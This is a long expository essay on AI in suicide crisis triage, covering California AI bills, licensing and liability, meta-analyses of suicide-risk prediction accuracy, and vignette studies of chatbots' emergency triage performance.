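Clinicians also have to keep what Marian tells them private, with exceptions for emergencies. The federal privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a health care provider disclose information if the provider believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat, and if the recipient is in a position to help. A program that sent every message above a threshold to the police would disclose information before anyone at the clinic had formed a belief about the person's case. This is a good argument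 against letting an AI decide alone to call the police. However, HIPAA applies to organisations such as clinics, hospitals and insurers, so the person who forms the belief does not need a licence.

The argument from duties also depends on current law. Legislators can place duties on companies, as the chatbot laws do when they require a referral to a crisis service. In California, a company that develops or uses AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Without a licensed clinician, Marian's family might still be able to sue the company, but the standard for judging its conduct would be less established. That is a reason to prefer a clinician until lawmakers and courts develop a better standard.

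### What a licence shows about competence

A patient in crisis can't check whether the person deciding about her is competent. A licence shows that the person has finished a course of study, worked under supervision and passed an examination. If the clinician practises badly, a board can restrict or revoke the licence, which also protects patients at the clinician's next workplace. A crisis centre can dismiss a bad counsellor, but it usually can't stop another centre from hiring that person.

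Legislators use licensing boards less than this argument might suggest. Of the 143 relevant state bills Shumate and colleagues examined, only 17 gave the boards a role in oversight, and 16 dealt with malpractice or liability for harm, while 100 included some civil penalty. California relies more on its boards, since a breach of AB 1979 counts as unprofessional conduct, according to Holland & Knight. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences supported the July version of the bill.

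A licence is only moderate evidence of skill in crisis triage. California requires new psychologists and therapists to have at least six hours of training or supervised experience in assessing suicide risk. A counsellor who has answered a crisis line for five years has probably had many more conversations with suicidal people than a therapist who mostly treats phobias. How accurately clinicians predict suicide is a separate question.

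Discipline also has limits, because a licensing board acts after something has gone wrong and against one clinician at a time. If a program regularly overlooks people who say they are a burden, it will do so at every clinic that uses it. Taking away one nurse's licence for approving its ratings leaves the program running everywhere else. The software also needs to be tested, and withdrawn if necessary, mainly by regulators and the organisations that buy it.

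### Where the professional bodies stand

The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (2025) treats AI as an aid and leaves psychologists responsible for the final decision. In a health advisory later that year, the association warned the public against using chatbots and wellness apps as a substitute for a qualified professional. The American Psychiatric Association has a position statement on "augmented intelligence", a term meant to stress that the software supports a human. Shumate and colleagues described both associations' statements in 2025 as mainly limited, without detailed practice guidelines or public policy recommendations. The statements are much clearer on whether AI should replace a clinician than on who should review the low scores a clinic receives.

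Some opponents of regulation agree that AI works best as a support for licensed staff. Many health professionals argued this when California legislators considered AB 2575, a bill on clinicians who override AI. Some did so in letters opposing the bill, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted. A spokesperson for the state's hospital association said that clinicians should have the final say over patient care, according to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language report on AB 1979. The hospital and medical associations were neutral on the final version of that law.

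The suicide prevention field has a tradition of using counsellors without a licence. The 988 network doesn't require one, so the people who run it evidently think a trained and supervised layperson can decide whether a caller is at imminent risk. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that only a licensed professional may approve such a judgement when software suggests it.

### Two text lines with the same counsellors

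Two text lines in the same county might both employ trained counsellors without a licence, who talk to each person and decide what help to offer. On the second line, a program also suggests a rating after each conversation, which the counsellor can accept or change. If a law requires a licensed professional to approve every AI rating, the second line has to hire clinicians or switch the program off. The first can carry on as before, even though without the program it has one less chance to notice a mistake.

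SB 903 might not have covered such a line, but a future law with a broader definition of triage could easily have this effect.

A supporter of the licence rule could reply that software changes the counsellor's work. If she sees a "low" rating on her screen, she may take less notice of a worrying answer. That is possible, but a psychologist might be influenced in the same way. The line could reduce the risk for both by showing the program's rating only after they have given their own.

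The supporter has a better reply if nobody talks to the person at all. Much of a counsellor's skill is in finding things out during a conversation, and someone who has only Marian's few lines and a score can't use that skill. She has to interpret the message from experience, and clinical training could help her. Even then, it would often be safer for an unlicensed counsellor to phone Marian than for a psychologist to approve the score without speaking to her.

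A more consistent rule for most triage would let anyone who may lawfully make a decision without software also make it with software. A clinic shouldn't be able to buy a program to get around a law that requires a licensed clinician to choose between admitting Marian and sending her home. Similarly, a trained counsellor who may lawfully decide how to respond to a text should still be allowed to decide when software suggests a rating. AB 1979's ban on AI working independently roughly follows this principle.

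### Protecting jobs

Licensing also protects the people who hold licences, by limiting who can compete with them. In California, unions were open about wanting to protect their members from AI. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that labour leaders pushed for nine AI bills and told Newsom that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed two, which would have protected health care workers.

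Such an interest counts against a rule mainly when the rule excludes people who could do the job safely, as SB 903 would have done with emergency physicians and experienced crisis counsellors.

A rule based on demonstrated competence in crisis work would be harder to dismiss as protectionism. A state could, for example, test crisis counsellors on triage, certify those who pass and let a board withdraw the certificate. This would keep most of the benefits of a licence while drawing on a larger group of people.

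### Who answers for a bad rating

Suppose the clinic gives its nurse ten minutes to approve sixty ratings. She misses Marian's, and Marian comes to harm. Because the nurse's name is on the approval, the vendor can say its program only made a suggestion, and the clinic can say it employed a professional to catch mistakes. But the nurse didn't choose the program, the threshold or the pace. A rule requiring a licensed person's signature can make this worse, because it guarantees there is a clinician to blame.

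AB 2575 was meant to stop vendors from escaping liability altogether by blaming the nurse who failed to override their software. The California Nurses Association and the California Labor Federation sponsored the bill, according to the Medical Board of California. In tort law, a "superseding cause" is a later event that ends liability for an earlier mistake by breaking the link between that mistake and the harm. The bill's final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed a clinical decision support system from using a health worker's failure to override it as such a cause. Vendors already can't defend themselves by saying the software acted on its own.

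The defence might have failed in Marian's case even without the bill, because anyone can foresee that a nurse with ten seconds per patient will miss something. But the bill would have saved her family from having to argue this in court.

The family would still have had to prove its case against the vendor, which could have presented evidence on causation, others' share of the fault, and its own precautions, such as clear warnings to the clinic about what the program tends to miss. A jury might have put half the blame on the clinic for the pace, a third on the vendor for a weakness it had kept quiet about, and the rest on the nurse. The liability clause didn't apply to malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians, so the nurse would have remained responsible for her own carelessness.

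AB 2575 would also have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," the software's output. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's procedures, except any that required them to defer to the software. The union National Nurses United presented this protection as a right to override unsafe outputs without fear.

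The California Hospital Association, the hospitals' lobby, objects in its *Bill Tracker* that the bill would have prohibited hospitals from acting against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". This overstates the bill. A hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for poor care, and the Labor Commissioner, the state official who would have enforced the rule, could have considered evidence that poor care was the real reason. But a bad override is also poor care, so the commissioner would have had to work out which of the two the hospital was punishing.

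Newsom vetoed the bill largely over this difficulty. Holland & Knight report that he considered the "solely" test impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The drafters had tried to avoid the problem by specifying that the commissioner didn't have to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care, and that the commissioner's finding wouldn't determine a malpractice or licensing case. But Newsom had a point, because it would be hard to judge why a hospital had dismissed a nurse without forming some view of how well she had done her job.

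His objection doesn't apply to the rule on superseding causes, which courts would have handled. Nonalgorithmic points out that the veto message didn't discuss that rule. Legislators could reintroduce it on its own without giving the Labor Commissioner any new work.

They could also restore a part of AB 2575 that was removed before the final vote. The June version, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026), would have let staff request a list of every decision support system their clinic used for patient care, with summaries of how each system produced its outputs, what data its developers had trained it on and how they had validated it. A nurse who has to catch a program's mistakes needs that information at least as much as the hospital managers who will receive developers' documentation under SB 503.

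In the GovBuddy text, SB 903 would have protected clinicians whose employers required them to use a tool only from discipline and other enforcement under the bill itself, not from malpractice suits. The protection also applied only if the software alone had caused the violation. The nurse would probably have been protected if the program hid Marian's message and showed only a rating. But if she could open the message and her manager allowed her ten seconds for it, the protection might not have applied, because the pace, not the software, would have caused the violation.

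In that case, she would have had to rely on another clause, which made employers responsible for directing clinicians to use required or authorised tools in compliance with the bill. She could have argued that nobody can review sixty cases in ten minutes, so the clinic had directed her to break the rule. That might have persuaded a board to be lenient, but the bill didn't guarantee leniency.

The two bills together suggest a fair way to divide responsibility. The nurse should answer for how she judged the facts if she had the time and the means to see them. The clinic should answer for the threshold, the staffing, the pace and any unopened messages. The developer should answer for faults it knew about or should have found. SB 903 gave developers no responsibility, while AB 2575 dealt with them only through lawsuits, which begin after someone has been hurt.

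### Which decisions should need a licence

The case for a licence is strongest when triage turns into diagnosis or treatment. Deciding whether to admit Marian, discharge her from an emergency department, change her treatment or certify that she should stay in hospital after the first 72 hours requires clinical knowledge that a counsellor's training doesn't cover. The law already has a standard of care for these decisions. A clinic can also reasonably let only a licensed person decide that a patient who has shown signs of suicidal thinking can safely wait, because the clinic has accepted responsibility for her care and can usually consult her records.

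Only someone authorised by law can start a short involuntary hold, and in California that may be a police officer. Sending emergency responders without consent requires a trained person who has talked to the individual if at all possible and can consult a supervisor. Unlicensed counsellors on 988 already do this. Software shouldn't make either decision alone, because both can lead to force against someone who has done nothing wrong.

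A human also needs to read the messages that software has scored as low-risk, but the arguments for requiring a licence are weak here. A trained counsellor could read them all, phone anyone who worries her and pass the difficult cases to a clinician. There is even less reason to require a licence, or any prior approval, when software moves Marian up the queue, offers her an earlier call or shows her the 988 number, since doing any of these by mistake does little harm.

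## Statistical studies of suicide prediction

When a clinic leaves Marian's message unopened because its score is low, it is relying on a prediction that she will be safe until Monday. Researchers have tested such predictions since the 1950s, whether they come from a clinician, a questionnaire or a program. In a cohort study, researchers follow a group of patients, often through old records, and compare the predictions with what happened to each person. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies.

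### Fifty years of risk factors

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Kleiman and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies that had tried to predict suicidal thoughts or behaviour from facts about a person, such as a diagnosis or an earlier attempt. Prediction was only slightly better than chance and hadn't improved in fifty years.

No clinician relies on one fact alone, so *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) cites a 2016 meta-analysis by Large and colleagues. It covered 37 studies in which researchers combined at least two facts to identify high-risk psychiatric patients. Over an average of 63 months, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, against 0.9% of the rest. But about 95% of the high-risk patients didn't die by suicide, and 44% of those who did were outside the high-risk group.

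The ninth question of the PHQ-9, for which Marian ticked "several days", has the same limits. Teismann and his co-authors describe a study of more than 80,000 people who had filled in the questionnaire. Over four years, about 1 in 3,000 of those who reported no thoughts of death or self-harm died by suicide, compared with about 10 in 3,000 of those who reported such thoughts nearly every day. A clinic has good reason to phone everyone who answers "nearly every day", but 99.7% of the people in the study who gave that answer did not die by suicide during those four years.

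In 2019, Belsher and colleagues reviewed statistical models that combine many facts about a patient. According to *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*, most of the models had good overall accuracy, at 0.80 or higher, but a predictive value of 1% or less.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a health system has 100,000 patients, of whom 200 (0.2%) will attempt suicide in the next three months. Its software predicts these attempts with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%.

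| | Will attempt | Won't attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 4,990 | 5,090 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,810 | 94,910 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The software classifies nearly 95% of the patients correctly. But only 100 of the 5,090 people it flags will make an attempt, so its positive predictive value is about 2%, and it misses another 100 who will. Overall accuracy is misleading here because a program that never flagged anyone would be right 99.8% of the time.

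The flag is still informative, because a flagged patient has about a 1 in 51 chance of making an attempt, compared with about 1 in 950 for everyone else.

### What machine learning added

Machine-learning software can search thousands of facts in a health record for combinations that a researcher wouldn't think to test. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of such software, with 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Follow-up ranged from 30 days to more than a year.

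In the cohort studies of suicide prediction, sensitivity was 45% and specificity was 95%, close to the invented example. At a base rate of 0.7%, the positive predictive value was 6%. For self-harm, sensitivity was 46% and specificity was 95%, with a positive predictive value of 17% at a base rate of 2.1%. The software therefore rated more than half of the people who later died or harmed themselves as low-risk. Spittal and his co-authors concluded that it predicts no better than the older questionnaires, and not well enough to screen patients or prioritize them for treatment.

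If anything, these figures overstate the software's performance. When a study reported several follow-up periods, the reviewers used the longest, which raises the predictive value, and they usually used the results of the best-fitting model. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

Some studies reported much better results because of how the researchers chose the patients. Case-control studies compare people who have harmed themselves with people who haven't, so the researchers set the share of cases in the data. Pooled sensitivity for self-harm was 82% in these studies, against 46% in the cohort studies.

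A 2017 model by Walsh and colleagues, which raised hopes for the field, was built on this kind of data. Figures extracted by Spittal and colleagues show that it had a positive predictive value of 80%, but 63% of the patients in the sample had attempted suicide. At a base rate of 2.1%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a predictive value of about 5%. In two tests on new patients, the model's risk estimates were far from the observed outcomes, although adjusting them to the new data helped in one.

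Results for young people look similar. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, another meta-analysis, gives a sensitivity of 51% and a specificity of 96% for self-injury without suicidal intent.

### The case for the models

A month after Spittal's review, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, argued that pessimism about predicting suicide is "not evidence-based". They reviewed 167 models and 29 tests of models on new groups of patients. The median C index in those tests was 0.81, about the same as for models that doctors use for heart disease. A C index of 0.81 means that, given one person who later had the outcome and one who didn't, the model gives the first a higher score about 81% of the time.

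In their review, only 14 of the 167 models had been tested on new groups of patients, and every study that developed a model was at high risk of bias. The reviewers found five models that ranked patients well and gave realistic estimates of risk. One is OxMIS, which estimates the one-year risk of suicide in people with severe mental illness. The other four, by Simon and colleagues, estimate the risk of an attempt or death in the 90 days after a medical visit. Even these overestimated the risk of death two- to fourfold in the patients with the very highest scores.

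The two reviews contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Spittal's team asked how many flagged people later harm themselves, while Seyedsalehi and colleagues asked mainly whether people at greater risk get higher scores. The software in the invented example ranks people usefully but is still wrong about 98% of those it flags, so the clinic's response to a flag is what matters.

A cheap and harmless response can be worthwhile even if most flags are false. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, a defence of such models, cites an economic study of primary care in the United States. At a specificity of 95%, a safety plan and follow-up calls were cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. For a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the threshold was 1.7%. The invented software's predictive value of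 about 2% meets both thresholds, but it is far too low to justify sending the police to 5,090 homes.

Spittal and his co-authors reply that a tool can be cost-effective and still miss more people than it finds, and that many of those it misses would have benefited from the same help. This objection is strong if the clinic gives the help only to flagged patients, but weaker if everyone gets ordinary care and flagged patients also get a phone call. The economic case supports using a score to give Marian more attention, but not to leave her message unread.

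### A year's risk and tonight's danger

Most of these studies predict outcomes over months or years, but a triage nurse needs to know about the next few hours. Predictive value falls as the period shortens, because fewer people die by suicide in a day than in a year. Teismann and his co-authors use the sensitivity of 56% and specificity of 79% from Large's meta-analysis to model predictions for patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital. They estimate about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction over one year and about 4,600 over one day. These figures are modelled and assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same over every period.

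Measured results show a similar decline. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* reports that, among the 5% of patients whom the software rated most at risk, about 1.6% died by suicide within 180 days and about 0.2% within seven days.

Long-range models also tend to find people whose risk has been high for some time. Researchers in New South Wales used past hospital visits and other information to build a 30-day model for about 28,000 people receiving treatment for opioid dependence. According to *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide*, the model flagged about 5,160 of them each month, only about 450 of whom it hadn't flagged the month before. Such a list could help a service decide whom to follow up over the coming months, but it would probably not reveal that a former patient who was well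 in spring had stopped sleeping this week.

If the nurse phones Marian and learns that she intends to kill herself tonight, the nurse can act on that present intent without estimating how many people in Marian's position eventually die. Teismann and colleagues compare this to treating chest pain, where a doctor responds to how serious the pain is now rather than first working out who will die of a heart attack. A clinician can likewise assess Marian's current suicidal thoughts, intent and plans and match her care to their severity.

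This doesn't fully solve the statistical problem. Most people who are severely suicidal won't die in the near term, and some who do die will have seemed less ill, according to the same article. Between 50% and 60% of suicidal people don't tell others, and 11% to 17% of people who have attempted suicide report having had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand. Even if Marian answers every question honestly at ten, her risk could be much higher by midnight.

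Still, judging present danger among people who have contacted a crisis service has a big advantage, because the base rate is much higher. In a second invented example, a crisis line receives 10,000 contacts, and 500 of them (5%) are from people in immediate danger. Software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity correctly flags 450 of these people, misses 50 and wrongly flags 950 others. The positive predictive value is therefore about 32%, compared with 2% in the first example.

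The improvement comes from the base rate, not the better software. The first example's software, with 50% sensitivity, would have a predictive value of about 34% on the same crisis line, but it would miss 250 people instead of 50. A vendor who advertises only the share of flags that are correct could make the more dangerous product look slightly better.

The same arithmetic applies to the safety layer that Areias and colleagues built. In their simulated conversations, most of which were unsafe, about 95% of its flags were correct. If 5% of conversations were unsafe, only about 24% of its flags would be correct.

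Even a predictive value of 32% is too low to send police or an ambulance automatically, since about two in three dispatches would go to someone who wasn't in immediate danger. A counsellor could talk to all 1,400 flagged people first. The 50 people the software missed are harder to find, because they are among 8,600 contacts with low scores. A counsellor who spent two minutes reading each contact would need about 287 hours to find all 50, assuming she recognised every one of them. Unless the service spends that time, its software alone decides what happens to those 50 people.

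### What the NICE guideline asks for

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) says in NG225, its 2022 guideline on self-harm, that professionals should not use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home (University of Manchester, *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*). NICE also advises against sorting patients into low, medium and high risk for these purposes.

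The main reason is that the tools are wrong in both directions. A high score can lead a clinician to restrict someone's freedom or postpone trauma therapy, even though most people with high scores won't die by suicide. A low score can reassure staff about a patient who still needs help. A *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023), which asks them to follow the guideline, puts the tools' positive predictive value below 5%, which means that over 95% of high-risk ratings are wrong. The letter describes the tools as "wrong over 95% of the time", but that figure doesn't cover their low-risk ratings. The tool in the first example is right about most patients, but it gives low ratings to half of the people who will attempt suicide.

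NICE wants a mental health professional to carry out a psychosocial assessment after someone has harmed themselves, even if that person doesn't have a high risk score. The professional should work with the patient to understand why it happened, find out what the patient needs and make sure they get it, and give their family or carers information about their condition. The assessment should also cover how to keep the patient safe now and in the longer term.

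Seyedsalehi and colleagues object that the evidence review behind these recommendations is very limited because it included only two studies. They also report a practical argument for prediction models. Mental health services can't give everyone intensive care at once, so somebody has to decide who needs it most, and without a model that person has only their own judgement.

The second point matters more for triage, because the nurse can learn from a needs-based assessment what might help Marian, but not whether to phone her before the other thirty people in the queue. Teismann and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest considering the severity of a patient's present state along with their needs. They say a patient can usually tell the story of a crisis in about ten minutes, but hearing from all thirty-one people would still take more than five hours.

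Some evidence suggests that services can work this way. The same article reports that a mental health service on Australia's Gold Coast replaced risk categories with an assessment of needs and severity, and that repeat visits after a suicide attempt fell by 35%. This is an association, so other changes in the service may explain part of the fall.

The guideline isn't a statute. NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) says professionals should take it "fully into account" alongside each patient's needs and preferences. The guideline also concerns people who have harmed themselves, and Marian hasn't mentioned doing so. A clinic that assesses everyone could argue that it uses scores only to decide who is seen first, not who gets treatment. That argument is much weaker if some patients wait all weekend as a result.

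### Errors in different groups

An overall sensitivity figure can hide large differences between groups of patients. In the first example, the software found 100 of the 200 people who would attempt suicide, a sensitivity of 50%. It might have found 88 of 160 in a larger ethnic group (55%) but only 12 of 40 in a smaller one (30%).

Some researchers have checked for such differences in older risk scales. *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide* compares four scales in 4,000 episodes of self-harm, using the area under the curve, a measure of ranking for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Manchester Self-Harm Rule scored only slightly lower for men (0.69) than for women (0.72). The ReACT rule worked less well for people with no known history of self-harm (0.60) than for those who had harmed themselves before (0.67). Staff are also less likely to be watching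 people with no known history.

These results are somewhat reassuring about sex and age, but they don't show whether the scales miss more people in one group at the threshold a clinic uses. They also can't be applied to machine-learning models. Spittal's meta-analysis can't show differences between the sexes because the reviewers combined the figures for men and women when a study reported them separately.

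Another concern is that most of the data come from a few regions. Of the 196 models and tests in the review by Seyedsalehi's team, only 12 came from outside North America, Europe and Australia, and 26 of the 29 tests on new patients used American data. A clinic in Dublin or Manchester would need to test a model on its own patients, and a clinic in California would need to test it on any group that was small in the original data. The documentation that California's SB 503 requires from developers could help if it lists missed cases separately for each group.

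### How well clinicians predict

None of this shows that a clinician would predict better. *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm* (Woodford, Spittal and colleagues) pooled eight evaluations with 22,499 predictions that clinicians had made without a validated scale. Most of the patients had come to an emergency department, and the rest were in psychiatric hospitals. The clinicians identified 31% of the patients who later harmed themselves or attempted suicide. Only 22% of the patients they rated high-risk did so.

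| Who or what predicted | Outcome | Follow-up | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined risk factors (Large and colleagues) | Suicide | 63 months on average | 56% | 79% | 5.5% |
| Machine learning, cohort studies (Spittal and colleagues) | Suicide | 30 days to over a year | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Machine learning, cohort studies (Spittal and colleagues) | Hospital-treated self-harm | 30 days to over a year | 46% | 95% | 17% |
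| Clinicians without a scale (Woodford and colleagues) | Self-harm or suicide attempt | 1 to 24 months | 31% | 85% | 22% |

The software's accuracy can't be compared fairly with the clinicians' because they assessed different kinds of patients. Nearly all of the clinicians' patients had recently harmed themselves or entered a psychiatric hospital, and such patients are difficult to tell apart. Many of the programs assessed general hospital patients, most of whom are easy to rate as low-risk, which helps explain the software's higher sensitivity and specificity. The clinicians had a higher predictive value because self-harm was much more common among their patients.

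There are two further problems. Woodford and colleagues usually counted a rating of "medium" as low, so clinicians got no credit for the concern that led them to choose it. Clinicians also act on their ratings, so if a nurse rates Marian as high-risk and gets her help that works, the study counts the rating as a false alarm.

Comparing methods on the same patients is more informative. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict* summarises a 2017 study in which most scales did no better than ratings by clinicians or by the patients themselves, and some did considerably worse. The patients' own ratings did at least as well as most scales, which is a good reason to ask for them.

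Clinicians are worst at predicting the rarest outcome, death by suicide. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score for estimating suicide attempt* describes a study in which clinicians predicted attempts moderately well (area under the curve 0.73) but predicted deaths no better than chance. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* describes a treatment trial for self-injury in which clinicians predicted 74% of the cases where a patient went on to self-injure, but also predicted self-injury in about half of the patients who didn't.

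Clinicians also often disagree with one another. In *Reliability of Suicide Risk Estimates* (Kolochowski, Kreckeler and colleagues, 2024), 256 psychotherapists and psychology students rated 24 written cases as low, moderate, severe or extreme risk. Agreement was 0.44 among the psychotherapists and 0.35 among the students, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When the psychotherapists rated the same cases again two weeks later, their agreement with their own earlier ratings was only 0.59.

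Raters agreed most on the cases at either end of the scale. Marian, with her poor sleep and her remark about her sister, is probably somewhere in the middle, so two competent psychologists could easily rate her message differently. Such disagreement also limits how well researchers can evaluate software that judges present danger, because they often have only clinicians' ratings to compare it with.

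Poor prediction is therefore a good reason not to let a score alone decide that Marian can wait or that the police should visit her. It does little to justify having a clinician approve the score if the clinician only makes a second prediction from the same few lines, since a human adds much more by phoning her.

Research has not yet settled whether that human needs a licence. *Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment across health professionals* (Torino, Delvecchio and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for a study of this question. The researchers know of no published study that directly compares licensed mental health professionals with other health workers and the general public. They plan to give written cases to ten groups, from psychiatrists to people with no clinical background. Half of each group will get about five minutes of training and use the Columbia scale.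 The researchers expect experience with suicidal patients to matter more than profession, but they have not published results yet.

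## Controlled tests of chatbots on crisis cases

A vignette is a written case with an agreed answer. Researchers can give the same vignette to fifteen chatbots in an afternoon and count how often each one underrates or overrates the urgency. They don't have to wait months to see who comes to harm, as they do when they study health records. But the people in vignettes are fictional, so researchers can't learn what would have happened to them if they had followed the chatbot's advice.

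### Fifteen chatbots and 112 psychiatric cases

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models from eight companies in March 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4. Two psychiatrists chose 28 kinds of case, such as depression with a risk of suicide. GPT-5.4 wrote a version of each for four levels of urgency, and one of the psychiatrists checked all 112 versions. Fifty clinicians then rated the cases independently.

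Each chatbot read one message per case and chose one of four levels.

| Agreed answer | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 46% | 54% | Not possible |
| Assessment within a week | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Assessment within 24 to 48 hours | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Immediate assessment | 94% | Not possible | 5.5% |

The chatbots under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%). The true rate could plausibly be from 1.8% to 15.9%, a wide range because the test had only 28 emergency cases. When at least three-quarters of the clinicians rated a case as an emergency, the chatbots under-triaged it 8.1% of the time. In all their other mistakes, they rated cases as more urgent than they were.

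This caution also sends many less urgent cases for immediate assessment. Suppose a service receives 100 emergencies and 1,000 people who need an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. At these rates, a chatbot would send about 94 of the emergencies and about 476 of the others for immediate assessment. The service might accept this if "immediate assessment" means a phone call from a nurse, but if it means an ambulance, about five in six trips would be unnecessary.

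In the emergencies they missed, chatbots often recognised that someone had deteriorated badly or could no longer keep themselves safe, but recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours because they found no active suicidal intent or violence. In an invented example, Marian's sister writes that Marian has hardly eaten or drunk for days, doesn't know what day it is and went out last night without shoes or keys. Marian hasn't talked about dying. The agreed answer is immediate assessment. One chatbot tells the sister to take Marian to an emergency department now. Another describes the same decline accurately but recommends an assessment within two days because it finds no suicidal intent.

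The chatbots expressed high confidence in about 96% of their answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. Having a nurse check only the low-confidence answers would not have caught any of those emergencies.

The test also left out the hardest part of Marian's case, which is asking her for the facts she didn't give. Marian wrote only a few lines, while each test message contained every fact needed for the right answer, and half of them ran to more than 560 words. The 5.5% therefore measures how often chatbots miss an emergency that someone has already described in full.

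The researchers had told the chatbots that the task was psychiatric triage, which might have made them more careful than usual. When the researchers left this out of a second set of instructions and asked only for a one-sentence recommendation, the chatbots still recognised 96% of the emergencies.

Some of these models are already out of date. By August 2026, Grok-3 and Grok-4 were no longer available through the service the researchers had used, and other teams have since tested newer models such as Claude Fable 5. But newer models aren't reliably safer at this task. Weilnhammer's team compared an older and a newer model in each of four families. The newer model recognised a larger share of emergencies in two families, a smaller share in one and the same share in the other. Three of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes its own chatbot and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

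### ChatGPT Health and its crisis banner

ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer tool for health questions, did much worse in a test by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York. They reported in *Nature Medicine* that it under-triaged more than half of emergencies. According to NDTV, the paper appeared on 23 February 2026, less than seven weeks after the tool's launch.

The team used 60 scenarios from 21 medical specialties, according to Medical Economics. They varied each scenario in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a remark that played down the symptoms. Physicians set the right answers on a four-level scale, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

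The headline figure of 51.6% is 33 of 64 responses. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that all 64 came from four vignettes. Two were about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Only three of the 30 pairs of scenarios concerned mental health, so the figure provides very little evidence about how often the tool would miss a suicidal patient.

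The odds of a less urgent recommendation were nearly twelve times as high when a case included a remark that minimised the symptoms, according to epocrates. Marian's message also minimises her danger, since it is mostly about poor sleep and an appointment.

The second result concerns the banner directing users to the 988 lifeline, which ChatGPT Health is designed to show when they describe thoughts of self-harm. Medical Economics reports that the banner sometimes appeared in lower-risk conversations and failed to appear when users described specific plans. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, an article on an app maker's website, puts the count at four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts.

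A specific plan is one of the most serious answers on the Columbia scale, so the banner was missing in cases where users badly needed it. Companion chatbot laws in nearly a dozen states now rely on this kind of automatic referral. The result suggests that regulators should test whether referrals appear, and in which cases, instead of accepting the existence of a referral feature as enough.

### Letters and sentences

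Ramaswamy's team made ChatGPT Health answer with a letter from A to D, using only the information in the message and without asking questions. People at home don't use a chatbot this way, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran two experiments to test how much of the failure rate came from the format, and got nearly opposite results.

In the first, they gave five models 17 of their own scenarios. The models did somewhat better when they answered patients' messages freely (70.1% correct) than under the exam conditions (63.6%). Most of the difference appeared in one case of worsening asthma, for which the right answer was the emergency department. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the letter for a less urgent option all 25 times, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in sentences. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

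The free answers did worst in the second experiment, which tested six models on Ramaswamy's own 60 vignettes. This weakens the first experiment's seemingly strong evidence that the exam caused the errors.

| How the researchers presented the case | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's wording, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |
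| Patient's wording, answer in sentences | 78.7% | 50% |

The researchers had two language models convert the free-text answers into letters. Every apparent miss among these answers on the four emergency vignettes was a recommendation to see a doctor the same day. That counted as "within 24 to 48 hours" because the scale has no option between that and "now". In 60% of the free-text answers, the chatbot also made its advice depend on something the patient should check or report first. In a real conversation, the patient could reply and the chatbot could change its advice, but a test with one message ends before the patient can reply.

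This makes the 50% less alarming, though not harmless. If Marian writes at ten on a Friday night, she may take "today" to mean "now" or whenever the clinic next opens. A triage system should make clear which it means.

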